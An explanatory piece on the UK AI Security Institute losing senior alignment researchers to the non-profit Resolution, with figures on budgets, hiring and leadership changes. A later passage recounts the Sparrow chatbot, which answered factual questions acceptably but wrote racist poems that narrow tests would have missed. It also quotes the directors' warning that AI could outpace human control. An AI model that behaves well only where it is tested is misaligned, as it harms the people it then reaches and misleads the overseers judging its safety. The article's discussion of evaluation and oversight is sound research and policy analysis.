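Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI pays less than the private sector, but they think it has been good at bringing top technical people into government. It had to ask for help to do so. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, with "a new challenge" in 2024. It wanted to hire people who were among the most heavily recruited in their fields.

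AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while applicants for other jobs have to meet the usual civil service nationality rules. This gives it a much larger pool of technical candidates, but it probably also means that more of its specialists have family or friends abroad and may one day want to go back, as Irving did.

Irving said the institute found talented junior people much easier to hire than senior researchers, and that the junior staff "sometimes can benefit from more experienced advice". His departure and those of his colleagues made the shortage of senior staff worse. A junior researcher can build a test, run it and analyse the results, but deciding that a developer's whole argument depends on a doubtful assumption, and telling the company so, usually takes someone who has seen many such arguments fail.

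UK AISI and its new neighbour, Resolution, may differ less in money per head than in their freedom to set salaries. The institute's annual budget is about $80 million, based on a comparison with its American counterpart in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Divided among 100 technical staff, that comes to $800,000 each, though the money also has to cover other staff, computing and grants. If Resolution had 60 staff and spent its unconditional $108 million over three years, it would have $600,000 a year for each of them. As a private non-profit, it can decide for itself how much of that to spend on salaries, which a government office cannot do.

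The institute was also replacing its leaders. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025, when he wrote its review of the year. In June 2026 the Civil Service advertised for a director, in *Director AISI*, and for a chief research officer, in *Chief Research Officer*. By late November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. A new chief research officer would presumably take over some of Irving's work.

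On 23 September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Unlike Irving, she kept a formal role at the institute, so officials there could still draw on what she knew. With a second job, she will probably spend less time with the people who build the tests, but she may have more influence over what ministers do with the results.

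These changes do not show that staff across the institute were leaving at an unusually high rate. New organisations often change leaders after a few years, and UK AISI described itself in August as "scaling rapidly". But an institute can grow and still lose experience. If five senior researchers leave and ten graduates join, it has more staff but may be worse at judging a safety case.

Irving remains one of the strongest advocates of working there. He thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments, because the companies already employ so many that one more adds little. A researcher may be right about an idea they believe nobody else at the company would pursue, but he argues that the company would probably pick up some of the work if they left. He also argues that a government could use their general knowledge on many questions. He accepts that it would probably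 be bad if everyone left at once.

He also named three things he could do at UK AISI but not at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He could work closely with national security staff, who know things about the risks that researchers outside government do not. He could also work near policymakers. And he could talk to other governments as part of a government himself, which mattered because "sometimes governments only listen to governments". When the institute presented its own research together with work by METR or Apollo Research, foreign officials paid more attention than they would have to those organisations alone.

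Irving's argument applies to non-profits as well as governments, so his move to Resolution is consistent with it. But he can no longer offer the three advantages he listed, and neither can Resolution.

### The Budget and the letter to the Prime Minister

The October Budget gave UK AISI an extra £120 million, which happens to be about the size of Coefficient Giving's whole grant to Resolution.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a larger Budget package of £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £120 million is presumably all or most of the package's money for testing. Downing Street does not list alignment research among the package's purposes.

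The effect of the money depends on how quickly the institute can spend it. It would add £40 million a year to an annual budget of roughly £60 million if spread over three years, or triple the budget if spent in one year.

| Money | Approximate amount in dollars |
|---|---|
| US counterpart of UK AISI, per year | $10 million |
| Alignment Project, first round | $36 million |
| UK AISI, per year before the increase | $80 million |
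| Resolution's grant, unconditional part | $108 million |
| Resolution's grant, total | $160 million |
| Extra money for UK AISI in the October Budget | $160 million |

Spending on the institute itself makes sense as a way to build assessment capacity. But computing power and contractors are easier to buy than senior researchers are to hire. If the institute cannot hire enough senior researchers, it may run many more tests with the same few people to interpret the results.

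The institute also has more to do. DSIT reported that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of the 2025–26 financial year. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations of their models. He also said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Each of these tasks requires people who can judge evidence about misalignment, and the work on standards especially requires senior staff.

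Burnham made the offer a day after receiving a letter from the institute's directors. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. They wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

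That sentence supports both activities that compete for the institute's staff. If nobody has reliable evidence that today's techniques will work on stronger models, someone has to develop better techniques, which was the purpose of the Alignment Project. Officials must also be able to tell whether a developer's claim to have solved the problem is true. A developer may present a technique's success on its current model as evidence that it will work on the next one, and the letter implies that an assessor should not accept this without further support.

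The letter also shows what Irving meant about being close to policy. The directors sent a technical judgement to the Prime Minister, and the next day he read part of it to a committee of MPs and asked the institute to publish the whole letter. An outside research organisation could have reached the same conclusion and published it months earlier without getting that response. But the episode is little evidence of whether the institute could still make such judgements as well as before, because the directors could draw on more than two years of work by people who had since left.

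### Did the state lose its experts or gain an outside adviser?

The departures can be seen as the government losing some of the people best able to use the research it paid for, or as the government having helped to bring together a group that it can still consult and that now has far more money and freedom than a civil service team.

The loss is easier to demonstrate. Five people is a large number in a field with few senior researchers, and they left before the grants could produce much. The departures had less effect on testing, because the Red Team did most of the published work on misalignment and completed its tests of GPT-6 Astra after the founders had announced Resolution. The institute lost more of its ability to understand theoretical results and connect them with those tests. UK AISI had only begun to build that connection, which was still weak, and the departures may have removed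 it.

Unlike the body in the worked example of a shrinking team, UK AISI has not lost most of its researchers. But the example treats all staff as equal, whereas the Alignment Team's members were the ones who knew the grants.

The case for an outside adviser depends partly on what Resolution studies. Its main question, which assessors also face, is whether there is a principled reason to expect a model that behaves well in training and tests to behave well on large tasks in the outside world. Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they then taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but readily wrote horribly racist poems, so a tester who asked only factual questions would have passed it.

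Resolution wants to understand when such failures happen and, if possible, to prove that a training method avoids them under stated assumptions. One aim is what its founders call an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level given enough training time and data. They want to prove this for simplified learners and then bring real training methods as close as possible to the conditions of the proof. They do not expect to prove it for real neural networks. With such a result, an official could ask a developer which of the conditions its method meets.

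Independence would make this advice more valuable. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment ("we might need to yell"). They also intend to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm, so UK AISI could read most of their work without paying for it.

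Limited access to models may restrict what they can contribute. Resolution's founders expected that some of the most capable models would not be widely available, and that a company might be unable to share one if others also had a say in who could have access. In September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models even from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A private organisation would be even less likely than the institute to see a new model before release.

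Resolution also has its own work, mainly trying to change how companies train their models, and nothing obliges it to drop a project when a British official needs an opinion within a week. The government could pay for that service under a contract, provided it still had staff who knew enough to commission the advice and judge it. The advisers might also be too generous about the 60 projects, since some advisers helped choose them.

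Resolution's staff could still advise UK AISI for a few days a month, which would suit both sides. UK AISI can attract good junior researchers but has too few senior people to advise them, while Resolution is gathering senior researchers and does not plan to train junior ones. The advice could help the institute's testers follow the theory behind the grants. This fits what Irving tells newer government institutes, which is to do some research themselves to build technical capacity, without trying to evaluate every risk alone, and then to combine their evidence with that of other governments and non-profits.

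That advice assumes that each government keeps its own researchers. Resolution could improve an institute that is already capable, but if UK AISI cannot replace the people it lost, a larger organisation in Berkeley will mostly produce more research that nobody at UK AISI has time to use.
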